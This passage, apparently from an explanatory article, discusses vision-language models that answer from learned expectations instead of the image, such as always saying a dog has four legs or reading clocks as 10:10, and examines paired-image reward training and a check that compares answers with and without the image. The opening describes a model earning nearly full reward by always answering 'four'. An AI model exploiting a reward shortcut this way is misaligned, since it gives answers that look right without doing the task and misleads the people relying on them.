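If nearly every dog in the training pictures has four legs, a model that always answers "four" earns nearly the full reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Developers can prevent this by pairing each normal picture with one altered to show a different number of legs and rewarding the model only when it gets both right, so that always answering "four" earns nothing.

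Training with this kind of reward may bias the model toward seeing oddities if half the pictures contain one. A prompt that reversed GPT-5's expectations had the same effect. The model may also learn to detect signs of editing instead of counting legs. Developers would have to test it on unedited pictures, both usual and unusual, to rule out these problems.

The reinforcement learning described earlier had mixed results. Training on evenly distributed clock times nearly eliminated the "10:10" bias but improved accuracy only a little, and GPT-5.2 was less reliable than GPT-5 at reporting that an image was missing. A gain from training may therefore not last into the next version, so anyone who depends on it should test each new model.

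### Comparing answers with and without the image

A run-time check is meant to catch unreliable answers before anyone acts on them, without changing the model. Asadi and colleagues describe a system for diagnosing heart conditions that compares a model's answers with and without the image. If the answer stays the same, the image may not have contributed to it. The check works with commercial models because it uses only their answers, and it requires one extra request per question.

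A correct answer about an ordinary image also often stays the same when the image is removed. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 photographs show an unusual count, and that the model gives the usual count for all the ordinary photographs and for 4 of the unusual ones. If the questions name the subject, so that the model always gives the usual count without the image, a system that flags every unchanged answer will flag 994 answers. Only 4 of those will be wrong, so staff would soon stop reading the warnings.

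The check can also miss the error it is meant to catch. Suppose the question is how many legs "this animal" has. Without the picture, the model can't identify the animal, so it may decline to answer or guess "two". With the picture, it recognises a dog and answers "four" from memory, without counting the legs. The check passes this answer because the response changed. To catch the error, the system would have to hide only the legs, as CWCD hides only one region of the X-ray.

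Comparing probabilities instead of just answers can reduce false alarms. Suppose a model gives "four" a probability of 90% without the image. If the image raises this to 99.9%, the odds have gone from 9 to 1 to 999 to 1, so the image has strongly confirmed the guess. If it raises the probability only to 91%, the odds have hardly changed, and the answer still rests almost entirely on the prior. A check that compares only the answers would treat these two cases alike. However, comparing probabilities requires access to them, and a model's confidence can also rise simply because it has recognised a dog.

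A system that discarded every flagged answer would lose many correct ones. It makes more sense to treat the flag as a reason to gather new evidence. A radiologist can look at the scan again, an inspector can go back to the gauge, and a blind person can scan the barcode.
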